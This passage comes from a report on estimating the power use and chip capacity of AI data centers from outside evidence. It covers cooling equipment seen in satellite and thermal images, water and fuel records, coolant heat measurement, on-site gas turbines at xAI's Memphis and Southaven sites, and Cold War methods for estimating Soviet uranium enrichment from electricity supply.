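where $n$ is the number of units, $C_{\text{unit}}$ is the capacity of each, and $k_{\text{cool}}$ is the cooling overhead. The overhead is there because the coolers also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. For example, if a building's chillers can remove 100 MW and the cooling overhead is 1.1, the IT power is 91 MW. A peak PUE of 1.4 then gives 127 MW of facility power. This is more than the chillers' capacity because facility power includes the electricity that runs the chillers, and they release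 that heat outdoors.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. Epoch AI's model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document lists a nominal capacity of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, or 4,396 W, so the permit figure comes to

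$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396\ \text{W} = 211.7\ \text{MW}.$$

The two numbers differ by less than 1%. However, the permit gives only a flow of water, and converting it to heat requires assuming that the towers cool the water by 10°F (5.6°C). If they cooled it by 8°C, the same flow would carry 305 MW. The match is good evidence that the model sized the towers correctly for standard conditions, but it doesn't show how much heat the towers could reject in other conditions.

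A cooling tower ton is also 25% larger than an ordinary ton of cooling because it includes the heat that a chiller's compressor adds. If the building used chillers at full capacity and their compressors added the standard 25%, about 169 MW of the 211.7 MW would come from inside the building and the rest from the compressors.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that each of the three operating buildings has 79 MW of IT power, far less than even 169 MW. Spare towers and an allowance for hot, humid weather could explain part of the gap, and Google may have left room for denser racks. 79 MW may well be the right estimate of what Google runs there today, but a verifier who wants an upper limit can't ignore the extra cooling capacity without evidence about its purpose, since 210.5 MW would support 2.7 times as many chips as 79 MW if the electricity were available.

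### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI found from the specifications of cooling products that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice what its model predicts, depending on the conditions in which the equipment runs. It hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it learned the true capacity. In other cases, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips. Further analysis led Epoch AI to the factor of 1.4 used earlier, which should cover 80% of its IT power estimates.

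Epoch AI tuned the model using the same reference data as these checks, and the largest error was originally higher, so the range of 77–118% may not apply to new sites. Some of the reference values are estimates, which also makes the checks somewhat weaker.

At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the images show rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each. Epoch AI had six estimates of the site's power, some from direct reports and others based on its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent estimate, and the highest estimate is 29% above that.

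Power is harder to estimate at sites that use more than one type of cooling equipment. The Colossus data center in Memphis, for example, has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), Epoch AI calculated its power at roughly 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW.

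Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. Epoch AI's cooling tower model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Evaporation lets a given flow of air carry off much more heat, so a fan on a cooling tower represents far more capacity than a similar fan on dry equipment. A verifier who mistakes dry equipment for cooling towers gets a limit that is too high to be useful. Mistaking cooling towers for dry equipment is worse because the resulting limit is below what the site can run.

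Epoch AI's model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data center buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. Such a building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Twenty thousand Trainium2s would need about 17 MW of IT power at the 0.87 kW per chip calculated earlier. Masanet describes systems that bring filtered outdoor air into the server rooms, sometimes after cooling it with evaporating water, and buildings that use them may have little distinctive equipment on the roof. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less viable as racks get denser. For now, the substation and the permits for backup generators still provide evidence of the load.

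### Why a best estimate is not an upper bound

If a verifier used Epoch AI's best estimates as limits, about half of all sites could exceed them, provided the errors in the estimates are symmetric. If each limit were 1.4 times the estimate, about one site in ten could still exceed it. The next table shows larger multipliers for the running example of 83 MW of IT power, assuming the errors follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale).

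| Chance that the true IT power is higher | Multiplier | Limit for the example site |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 83 MW |
| 10% | 1.40 | 117 MW |
| 5% | 1.54 | 128 MW |
| 1% | 1.84 | 153 MW |

The last two rows depend on the shape of the distribution, and a handful of checked sites is very little evidence of that shape. An error like the one at Fairwater also wouldn't follow a bell curve. The sites that Epoch AI could check have good public records, and an operator with undeclared chips might run a site that is harder to assess.

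Better statistics also wouldn't turn these estimates into upper bounds, because Epoch AI estimates the IT power that a site was built to supply, not the most that its coolers could handle. To calculate an upper bound, the verifier should assume a cooling overhead of 1, count every spare unit and allow for cool weather. If the specifications allow twice the predicted capacity, the limit for the Omaha building would be 421 MW, more than five times Epoch AI's estimate of its IT power.

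A limit that loose is of little use alone, and the site's electricity supply will often set a lower one. Cooling equipment is more useful for checking an operator's claims about a site. If an operator declares 50 MW of IT power but has installed coolers for 200 MW, it should be able to explain why. Cooling equipment is expensive, so companies have little reason to buy four times what they need.

### The dispute over satellite imagery

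Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it was difficult to determine the number, type or power consumption of the chips from an image.

The Federation of American Scientists' report was partly a reply. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who had contributed to Epoch AI's database, agreed that satellites can't observe GPUs or anything else indoors, but argued that images are still valuable as independent evidence of construction and visible equipment, and for broad estimates of capacity.

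The report's best example of independent evidence is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete. But a satellite image from April 3 showed that even the foundations were unfinished, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. The author acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but images also contradicted its original plan to open the site by the third quarter of 2025.

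This example concerns dating construction, but Heim and Pilz were skeptical about measuring computing power, so it doesn't really answer them. The Federation of American Scientists report takes a fairly similar view of measuring computing power. It warns that analysts can count cooling towers but can't determine how fast the fans are turning, so their results approximate capacity rather than measure energy use.

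Epoch AI's work since then has weakened one part of the 2024 argument, since power capacity can evidently be estimated from overhead images. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described its error margins as "surprisingly narrow", which is a bit generous for a factor of 1.4. Heim and Pilz's objection about chip type still stands. At Horinger, knowing whether the chips came from Huawei or Nvidia changed the limit by a factor of 2.5, and images of the roof would not show which company made them.

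Images taken during construction may help an analyst estimate the number of chips. Before the roof goes on, the foundations sometimes show how many rows of racks the building will hold. This limit on racks wouldn't depend on the weather or the cooling equipment, but the number of chips per rack varies a great deal.

Images are also better for checking known sites than for finding new ones. The Federation of American Scientists report expresses doubt that analysts can reliably find even a very large data center without first knowing where to look, but Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW. Baker and colleagues suggested combining satellite or aerial images with inspections of suspect sites, which would resolve much of the uncertainty about what is inside.

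### Thermal images

Infrared cameras respond to heat, so they might seem to solve the problem of fan speed. Wasil and colleagues called infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers. Companies have since begun selling satellite images sharp enough to show individual pieces of equipment. The British company SatVu (2025) released a 3.5 m resolution thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, that shows the cooling systems and substations. The trade publication Payload reports that the image came from the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, whose camera later failed. SatVu launched HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026.

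SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* tells investors that thermal images will show when a new site starts running, or when only one building on a campus is drawing power. This is plausible, because idle equipment stays close to the temperature of its surroundings. DataCentreNews UK reports that the cameras work day and night and that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. Clouds block thermal infrared as well as visible light, although SatVu advertises monitoring in any weather.

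None of these claims includes an accuracy in megawatts, and there are physical reasons to doubt that it would be good. A surface 10°C warmer than its surroundings radiates only about 60 W more per square meter. Ten thousand square meters of such surfaces would radiate an extra 0.6 MW, less than 1% of the heat from a 100 MW site. The rest leaves mostly in warm air and water vapor, which hardly show up in a thermal image. The temperature of the equipment also depends on wind, sunlight and how the operator runs the fans. Because a fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed, running all the fans slowly often uses less power than running half of them at full speed. A site where every cooler is warm may therefore be lightly loaded.

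Resolution is also a limit, since at 3.5 m per pixel, one of the 5.5 m fans at Omaha would be less than two pixels wide. Drones can get much closer, though a verifier would usually need permission to fly one over a site. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to determine whether a site is operating and which type of cooling it has.

Coarser satellite data are even less informative about a particular site. A study using NASA measurements from 2004 to 2024 reported that data centers had warmed the land around them by about 1°C as far as 4.5 km away. Masley, a blogger, countered that the real effect would probably be too small to measure. A commenter on Masley's blog pointed out that the study had no comparison to separate the effect of data centers from that of ordinary urban growth.

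A simple calculation supports the skeptics. If a 100 MW site spread all its heat evenly over a circle with a radius of 4.5 km (64 square kilometers), each square meter would get 1.6 W, compared with a yearly average of well over 100 W from sunlight in most places. The site's 1.6 W is too little to warm the ground by 1°C, and most of the heat goes into the air anyway.

Other environmental measurements are also hard to attribute to data centers. Chakraborty (2024), in *Towards A Comprehensive Assessment of AI's Environmental Impact*, examined an area of Northern Virginia with six existing data centers. Light at night had increased about tenfold over eight years, and vegetation had declined. Chakraborty acknowledges that data centers alone can't account for these changes. Roads, houses and warehouses also produce light and replace vegetation, so these measurements can show that an area is developing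 but not how much power its data centers use.

### Water records

At a site with cooling towers, the water bill contains information about the heat. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.43 million joules, so a site that evaporates 3 million liters a day gets rid of

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000 \times 2.43 \times 10^6\ \text{J}}{86{,}400\ \text{s}} \approx 84\ \text{MW}$$

in this way. To use the formula, the verifier has to know how much water evaporated, not just how much the site took in. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, and the operator regularly drains some of the water to remove them. Suppose the site took in 4 million liters and discharged 1 million. A verifier who had only the first number and assumed that all of it evaporated would calculate 112 MW instead of 84 MW.

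Some heat also leaves a tower by warming the air directly, especially in cold weather. If a quarter of the heat left this way and evaporation carried away 84 MW, the total would be 112 MW. Water consumption therefore tends to give a minimum for the heat from cooling towers, rather than the maximum that a verifier needs. In hot, dry weather, it can instead overstate the heat, because the incoming air is warmer than the water and causes extra evaporation.

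Water records are almost useless for sites with dry cooling, because a closed system needs water only when the operator fills or flushes it. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a data center with 100 MW of IT power takes between 468,000 and 1.5 million liters. Cooling towers rejecting 100 MW by evaporation would use more than that in half a day. At a site with both dry cooling and cooling towers, such as Colossus, water records cover only the part of the heat load that the towers handle.

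Low water use is therefore weak evidence of a low load, and this problem is likely to grow as AI racks that accept warm coolant make dry cooling practical in more places. Saving water used to take more electricity, because chillers needed more with dry coolers than with towers. If racks accept coolant at 45°C or more, a site can save both water and electricity.

For the sites that do use cooling towers, verifiers may not be able to get the water records. Many large operators don't publish the water use of individual data centers. Researchers rely on estimates instead, and Masanet found that the choices made in existing studies could change an estimate for the United States by a factor of about 24. Many studies include the water used to generate a data center's electricity, which is unrelated to the heat leaving the site. For hydropower, published US figures can differ by a factor of about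 20, depending on how much reservoir evaporation the researchers attribute to electricity. A verifier should ignore these totals and ask for the site's own meter readings.

### Measuring heat on site

An inspector with access to the coolant pipes can measure the heat much more accurately. The heat that the coolant carries away is

$$Q = \dot{m}\, c_p\, (T_{\text{out}} - T_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\dot{m}$ is the mass of coolant flowing per second, $c_p$ is its heat capacity, and $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are its temperatures as it enters and leaves the server rooms. Water has a heat capacity of about 4,180 joules per kilogram per degree. If 2,000 kg of water flow through the rooms each second and warm from 30°C to 40°C, then

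$$Q = 2{,}000 \times 4{,}180 \times 10 = 83.6\ \text{MW},$$

almost exactly the IT power of the 100 MW example site.

The inspector can measure the flow without cutting into the pipes by clamping an ultrasonic meter onto the outside. The meter compares how long sound takes to travel with and against the current. With errors of 1.5% in the flow and 0.1°C in each temperature, and coolant that warms by 10°C, the heat measurement would be accurate to about 2%, or 1.7 MW. This is worse than the 0.5% of a good electricity meter but far better than any estimate from a satellite image. If the coolant warmed by only 5°C, the same temperature sensors would bring the total error to about 3%.

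Operators often add glycol to the water, which protects it from freezing but lowers its heat capacity. An inspector who assumed pure water would overestimate the heat, typically by several percent. This would make an upper bound looser but still valid, and testing a sample of the coolant would allow the inspector to correct most of the error.

The heat reading also depends on where the instruments are attached. In the loop between the chillers and the cooling towers, it includes heat from the chillers' compressors. A reading from the loop between the chillers and the server rooms covers only the heat from those rooms, so it is easier to compare with IT power. Even racks with liquid-cooled chips usually release some heat into the room, so the inspector also has to measure the water that serves the room's air coolers. Buildings cooled directly with outdoor air are much harder to measure because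 the air flows through many openings at uneven speeds and temperatures. Removing 83 MW of heat with a temperature rise of 12°C takes about 5,800 cubic meters of air per second.

Measurements from a single visit show only that day's load, and a storage tank can distort readings taken over a few hours. Permanent sensors with tamper-evident seals would be better because they could record the heat for weeks and through changes in the weather.

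A heat measurement is most useful when compared with an electricity reading for the same rooms. Suppose the operator's IT meter shows 75 MW while the coolant carries away 83.6 MW. Room fans, lighting and losses in the power equipment might explain a few megawatts of the difference, but probably not all of it. The rest could come from servers on a circuit that the meter doesn't cover, because they would still heat the coolant. Conversely, the heat reading doesn't include a room with a separate cooling loop, but the site's main meter still records that room's power if it comes from the grid.

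## Electricity generated on site

Since September 2025, a data center in Sterling, Virginia, has taken no electricity from the grid. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, the local utility told the owner, Vantage Data Centers, that it couldn't connect the site for many years, so Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines. They can produce a total of 132 MW, enough for about 53,000 B200s with the typical overheads used earlier. A verifier who asked the utility for the site's meter readings would find no load.

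### What the utility's meter misses

Uptime Institute's *Regulations for behind-the-meter power are emerging* (2026) describes behind-the-meter systems as dedicated power sources that bypass the grid and supply a facility over private lines. The source can be a gas turbine, a solar array, a nuclear reactor or a fuel cell, which makes electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. All of them connect on the customer's side of the utility's meter, so their output never passes through it. Over any period, the energy that the site uses is

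$$E_{\text{site}} = E_{\text{meter}} + E_{\text{generated}} - \Delta E_{\text{battery}},$$

where $E_{\text{meter}}$ is the energy from the grid, $E_{\text{generated}}$ is the output of the site's own generators, and $\Delta E_{\text{battery}}$ is the increase in the energy held in batteries. The utility knows only $E_{\text{meter}}$.

In the earlier example with three transformers, a metered peak of 110 MW meant that at most about 55,000 B200s could have run on grid electricity. A 100 MW generator behind the meter would raise that limit to 105,000 without changing the reading. A separate meter on each generator solves the problem, but only for generators that the verifier knows about.

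Batteries are less of a problem because they store electricity but don't generate it. AI sites with their own generators often have large batteries, since the load can change faster than a turbine can follow. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 324 MW of Tesla batteries at its Colossus data center in Memphis by May 2025. A battery installation planned for a Meta site in Ohio can supply 339 MW and holds 678 megawatt-hours (MWh), enough for two hours at full output. If the Memphis batteries have the same ratio, they hold about 648 MWh. That could power an extra 186,000 H100s for two hours, but it averages 0.9 MW when spread over a month. Recharging the batteries takes more energy than they delivered, so over the month they slightly increase the site's electricity use.

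Batteries can make a site's highest meter reading lower than its highest load. A site with charged batteries can briefly run more chips than its grid connection could supply, then recharge when the load is lower. The average load is a more reliable limit at such a site, as long as it has no generators.

### The turbines at Colossus in Memphis

xAI announced the first Colossus data center in June 2024 and began installing gas turbines soon afterward. The most detailed timeline is Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The law center represents opponents of the turbines, so its account isn't neutral, but it gives dates for the documents and photographs. In August 2024, it asked the Shelby County Health Department for any air permits covering the site, and the department had none. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025.

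In May 2025, the Memphis utility said that xAI was receiving 150 MW from the grid. According to the Federation of American Scientists report, 8 MW of this came from an existing substation and 142 MW from a new one. xAI had asked for another 150 MW, which the utility expected to supply that fall through a third substation.

Aerial photographs that the law center published in April 2025 showed 35 turbines. *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center* (De Chant, 2025) put the combined capacity of the 35 turbines at up to 421 MW, nearly three times the grid supply. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running. The law center then commissioned thermal images, which showed more than 30 running.

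xAI and the law center disagreed about whether the company was breaking the law. Data Center Dynamics and others reported that xAI was permitted to run 15 turbines, but the county hadn't yet decided on the application. xAI and the county maintained that temporary turbines didn't need a permit. The law center argued that the federal Clean Air Act required one anyway, and Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that this had long been the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) policy.

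On July 2, 2025, the county granted a permit for 15 turbines. Belanger (2025), in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*, reported that the permit expires on January 2, 2027, and that images showed 24 turbines still on the site. By October, the Federation of American Scientists found only 12 in a satellite image. The law center appealed the permit and the county's policy on temporary turbines, but the local air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot in December without ruling on its merits. In January 2026, the EPA revised its rules for turbines and stated that even portable or temporary ones need permits.

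The table shows how much the turbines changed the power limit. It gives the number of H100s first with typical overheads from the 100 MW example and then with low overheads and the peak draw that Latif and colleagues measured.

| Supply | Power | H100s, typical overheads | H100s, low overheads and measured draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, May 2025 | 150 MW | 86,000 | 130,000 |
| Grid and 35 turbines | 571 MW | 328,000 | 494,000 |
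| Grid, with the second 150 MW | 300 MW | 172,000 | 260,000 |

The Federation of American Scientists gives the site's capacity as 200,000 GPUs. xAI may not have been running all of them in the spring of 2025, and they weren't all H100s. Still, a verifier who counted only the utility's power would have calculated that the site could run no more than 130,000 H100s without power caps. Adding the turbines' capacity makes the limit valid but very loose, because some turbines were probably spares or ran below full output.

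### The power plant in Mississippi

xAI built its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, close to the Mississippi border. In July 2025, an affiliate bought the site of a former power plant on the other side, in Southaven. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, notes that the gas burns in Mississippi while the electricity crosses into Tennessee. A verifier who asked only the Memphis utility and the Tennessee regulators about Colossus 2 would therefore have missed its main power source.

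That July, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it wouldn't need air permits for the turbines. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), the regulator considered the turbines mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. Neighbors' noise complaints in November were the first public sign that turbines were running.

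The known number of turbines then rose quickly. xAI said in January 2026 that it was running 27. The civil rights organization NAACP sued in April, and its complaint put their capacity at 495 MW or more. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) cites court filings from around June that listed 57. In July, Reuters obtained emails between regulators and xAI's representatives that put the number without federal permits at 59, mostly in Southaven (summarized in Stanciuc (2026), *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). Gaffney reports that regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines in Southaven by July, when the plant's capacity was about 1,775 MW. Some of the differences probably reflect new deliveries, since the manufacturer of one model xAI uses says it can install a unit in 14 days.

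Mississippi had granted a permit for 41 turbines in March, and opponents appealed. In the NAACP's lawsuit, xAI argued that it had relied on the regulator's exemption. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting down the plant would threaten AI innovation and national security. The court refused on October 19. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, so the lawsuit continues. Stan reports that the judge accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position, but found that the position didn't bind the court and that the turbines weren't exempt as mobile sources.

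At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, Epoch AI's estimate of 946 MW of IT power at Colossus 2 implies 1,135 to 1,324 MW of facility power. The 1,775 MW of generating capacity at Southaven is 1.3 to 1.6 times as much, even before any grid supply. This margin is about what one would expect at a site that can't rely on the grid when a turbine fails. *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026) gives a ratio of generating capacity to load as low as 1.1 for engines and fuel cells, and around 1.5 for plants with large turbines. At typical overheads, 1,775 MW would run about 708,000 B200s, but Epoch AI's estimate of the computing speed at Colossus 2 corresponds to about 440,000.

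### Why a private power plant is weak evidence of cheating

Companies build their own power plants mostly because they can't get a grid connection soon enough. In northern Virginia, a connection can take seven years. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW data center in the United States about $550 million over its lifetime, while doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million. By these estimates, paying twice as much for electricity is worthwhile if it avoids a one-year delay.

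By mid-2026, Thomas had identified 59 US data centers planning their own generation, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW, more than a quarter of all planned US data center capacity. Developers had announced 92% of that 90 GW since the start of 2025. Only about 2 GW was operating, all of it from gas turbines and most of it xAI's. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF found about 114 GW of planned on-site gas power worldwide, in 115 projects.

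Many of these projects will be late or never happen. Haubert's forecast is much lower, with private generation serving 22.5 GW of new US data center load from 2026 to 2030, but that is still about 36% of all the capacity the company expects data centers to add.

Suppose that 36% of honest sites have their own generators and that every cheating site does. Finding a generator would then multiply the odds of cheating by 1/0.36, or about 2.8. If the verifier initially thought that 1% of sites were cheating, the probability that this site was cheating would rise to only 2.7%. An undeclared generator, or one that produced far more power than the declared chips could use, would be much more suspicious.

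### Fuel deliveries

A gas generator's fuel use sets a limit on its output:

$$P_{\text{generated}} = \eta \times \dot{V} \times H,$$

where $\eta$ is the generator's efficiency, $\dot{V}$ is the volume of gas it burns per second, and $H$ is the energy in each cubic meter, about 38 megajoules. A turbine with an efficiency of 35% needs about 650,000 cubic meters a day to produce 100 MW. The best large plants, which use the exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, reach about 60% and could produce 171 MW from the same gas. A verifier who doesn't know the type of generator has to assume the higher efficiency.

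A pipeline company has to measure the gas it delivers to an on-site power plant to bill for it, so its records are a good substitute for the missing electricity meter. Gas on this scale usually needs a new pipeline, which regulators have to approve. New Mexico blocked a pipeline that would have supplied a 2.45 GW plant for one of OpenAI's Stargate data centers.

Gas records can miss generators that take their fuel directly from a well, as some off-grid Bitcoin miners do. The records can also be filed under a different address, as at Southaven, where the gas goes to a different state from the data center. Solar arrays use no fuel, and a reactor typically refuels only every year or two, although nuclear regulators track its fuel closely.

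Diesel usually arrives by truck, and generating 100 MW takes around 600,000 liters a day, or about 20 tanker trucks, which would be hard to overlook. Air pollution rules also restrict its use. In the United States, a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces much stricter permitting, and Epoch AI calculates that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach that limit within hours. Backup generators can therefore power extra chips for a short time, but probably not for months without someone noticing.

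### Air permits and emissions

Air permits often list the model and capacity of each generator, which makes them more useful than a company's announcements. Thomas relied on them heavily. They can also reveal plans early. E&E News' *XAI wants to bring more gas turbines to Memphis* describes documents about the second data center that xAI's consultants sent to the EPA. The law center obtained the documents through an information request. The planned capacity would have required 40 to 90 turbines, based on the turbine models in the documents.

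Permit records can be incomplete. In the Colossus case, both Shelby County and Mississippi allowed turbines to run without permits. The Mississippi regulator knew about the Southaven turbines, and its correspondence documented them better than its permits did. Some governments have also made permitting less public. A 2025 Ohio law lets developers get approval for behind-the-meter plants within 45 days, with no public notice or hearing.

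Permits generally state how much a plant could emit if it ran at full output all year. The 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in the NAACP's complaint is such a maximum, so it indicates the plant's size rather than how much it runs. Legal thresholds can also affect what companies apply for. xAI's application for 15 turbines in Memphis put their formaldehyde emissions at nearly 10 tons a year, just below the level at which stricter rules apply. Capacity Media's *Musk's xAI data centre allegedly running illegal gas turbines* reports that community groups estimated 17.2 tons for all 35 turbines.

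Measuring air pollution is a poor way to estimate how much power a site generates. A study based on NASA data found that nitrogen dioxide rose by 3% after xAI arrived in Memphis, while Particle.news' *xAI Files Plan for 88-Acre Solar Farm Next to Memphis Colossus* cites University of Tennessee researchers who reported a 79% rise in peak levels near the site. Neither figure can be converted to megawatts, because the area also has an airport, a chemical plant and a utility's gas plant, and because emissions per megawatt-hour depend on the equipment. Fuel cells emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines, so a verifier who mistook them for turbines would underestimate their output by a factor of about 12. Carbon dioxide would be a better measure because it depends directly on how much gas the plant burns, but fuel records give the same information more accurately.

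### Equipment visible from above

Gas turbines are fairly easy to recognize in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists report describes round exhaust stacks and square air filters, usually in neat rows. Fences do little to hide them from above. Black fabric hides the Southaven plant from the road, but satellites and drones have photographed it repeatedly. Images can also show that a plant doesn't exist. Fermi America says on its website that its Texas power project is under construction, but Cleanview saw no noticeable activity there for months.

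Thermal images are more useful for generators than for cooling equipment, because the exhaust of a running turbine is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air. At Colossus, they refuted the claim that only 15 turbines were running. They don't show how much power each turbine is generating, so a verifier calculating an upper limit should assume full output.

The number of turbines is a poor guide to capacity unless the analyst can identify their model. The 35 turbines in Memphis averaged 12 MW each, and the first 27 in Southaven averaged 18 MW. If the 69 turbines counted in Southaven in July made up all of the plant's 1,775 MW, they averaged 26 MW. Multiplying 69 by the Memphis average would give 830 MW, less than half the plant's capacity.

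Smaller generators are harder to identify. Meta plans to use 813 gas generators of 450 kW each at its data center in El Paso, Texas. From above, units of that size could look much like the diesel generators that most data centers keep for emergencies.

A solar array large enough to power a large data center is hard to overlook. An array planned next to Colossus would cover 88 acres and produce about 30 MW, presumably at its peak. A solar array in a sunny place averages perhaps a quarter of its peak output, so supplying 100 MW around the clock would take nearly 1,200 acres (almost five square kilometers), plus batteries for the night.

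### Heat from the computers

A site's heat doesn't depend on the source of its electricity, so an inspector can measure the coolant without knowing about the generators. Estimates from cooling equipment also still work. The lowest such estimate for Colossus 1 was 200 MW, more than the 150 MW that the utility was supplying in May 2025. If most of the cooling equipment was already in place that spring, comparing the estimate with the grid supply would have suggested that the site had another source of power.

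The generators' waste heat rarely affects the measurement. A turbine that is 35% efficient releases about 186 MW of heat while it produces 100 MW of electricity, but most of that heat leaves through the exhaust stack and never reaches the data center's coolers. An exception is a site that uses the exhaust to run absorption chillers, which use heat instead of a compressor. Its cooling towers also reject some of the turbine's heat, so an upper limit based on the towers would be higher than necessary but still valid.

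Comparing heat with electricity can also reveal a generator that appears in no other record. If the coolant carries away much more heat than the electricity from the utility and the declared generators could produce, the verifier should look for both undeclared chips and their power source.

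## Earlier uses of power and heat to estimate hidden production

People used electricity or heat to estimate the output of closed sites long before AI data centers existed. US intelligence analysts did this in the 1950s to estimate how much material the Soviet Union was making for nuclear weapons, and outside researchers later applied similar methods to Pakistan's reactors. China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is a more recent case, and more similar to AI data centers because the hidden product was computation.

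### Uranium enrichment in the Urals

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to 90% or more. The first large enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors force a uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules with uranium-235 are about 1% lighter and get through slightly more easily. Each barrier enriches the gas very little, so a plant repeats the process in thousands of stages, each with at least one compressor. The US plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, had about 4,000 stages.

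Engineers measure a plant's output in separative work units (SWU), which combine how much uranium it processes with how far it separates the isotopes. If a plant draws an average power $P$ for a time $t$, and each unit takes an energy $e$, its output is

$$W = \frac{P \times t}{e}.$$

*Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* (Zhang, 2000) gives $e$ for diffusion plants as 2,300 to 3,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per separative work unit (SWU). The Portsmouth plant drew about 2,260 MW at its full capacity of 8.3 million SWU a year, or about 2,390 kWh per SWU.

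The CIA wanted to know $P$ for the Soviet diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk in the Urals. Henry Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture*, an article the agency later declassified, describes how his colleague Charles Reeves found it. In 1958, the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* printed a photograph of the control room for the region's electricity network. A schematic of the network covered one wall, with tape over the names and meters. Reeves, who had once run the equivalent control room for Boston, recognized one hydroelectric station because he had seen the layout of its transmission lines in a Soviet trade journal. He then identified the neighboring stations one by one.

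This took Reeves about five months. He used more than a hundred Soviet publications, reports from returned prisoners of war, and photographs from high-altitude balloons. According to one book, the first high-voltage line from a northern power station "to Sverdlovsk" was 102 miles long. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk instead. Eventually, he could count the lines that supplied the enrichment plant and calculate how much power they carried.

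In April 1959, Reeves estimated the plant's supply at 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and the analysts estimated from the pictures, without a meter reading, that his figure was about 10% too high.

Other CIA analysts tried to reach the same number by estimating how much electricity the region generated, subtracting what ordinary industry and households used, and attributing the rest to nuclear sites. This is essentially the power accounting Scher and Thiergart proposed for data centers, applied to a whole region. The method depends on knowing every other large user of electricity. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* describes a search of satellite photographs for new industries that could explain the area's large amount of power. The search found none, though clouds hid part of the region.

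Knowing the plant's power supply wasn't enough to determine how much uranium it enriched. Bukharin reports in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that by 1965 the United States had reasonably accurate figures for the electricity going into Soviet diffusion plants but was very uncertain about their efficiency. Even if Soviet plants were about as efficient as others, Zhang's range for $e$ gives anywhere from 2.9 to 3.8 million SWU a year at 1,000 MW. Better estimates would have required details of the equipment and how the plants ran it, which photographs couldn't provide.

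### Centrifuges

A centrifuge separates the isotopes by spinning the gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives its electricity use as 40–50 kWh per SWU, compared with about 2,500 for diffusion. ENEA, Italy's energy research agency, gives 50–60 and 2,400–2,500. The usual comparison of 2,400 with 50 is therefore about right, and a centrifuge plant needs roughly one-fiftieth of the power of a diffusion plant with the same output.

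| | Gaseous diffusion | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per SWU | 2,400 kWh | 50 kWh |
| Average power for 1 million SWU a year | 274 MW | 5.7 MW |
| Average power for 5,000 SWU a year (about 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium) | 1.4 MW | 29 kW |
| Cooling | Cooling towers, or a river or lake | No special system |

By the standard international inspectors use, centrifuges can enrich roughly enough uranium for one bomb in a year, using less electricity than a single rack of Blackwell GPUs.

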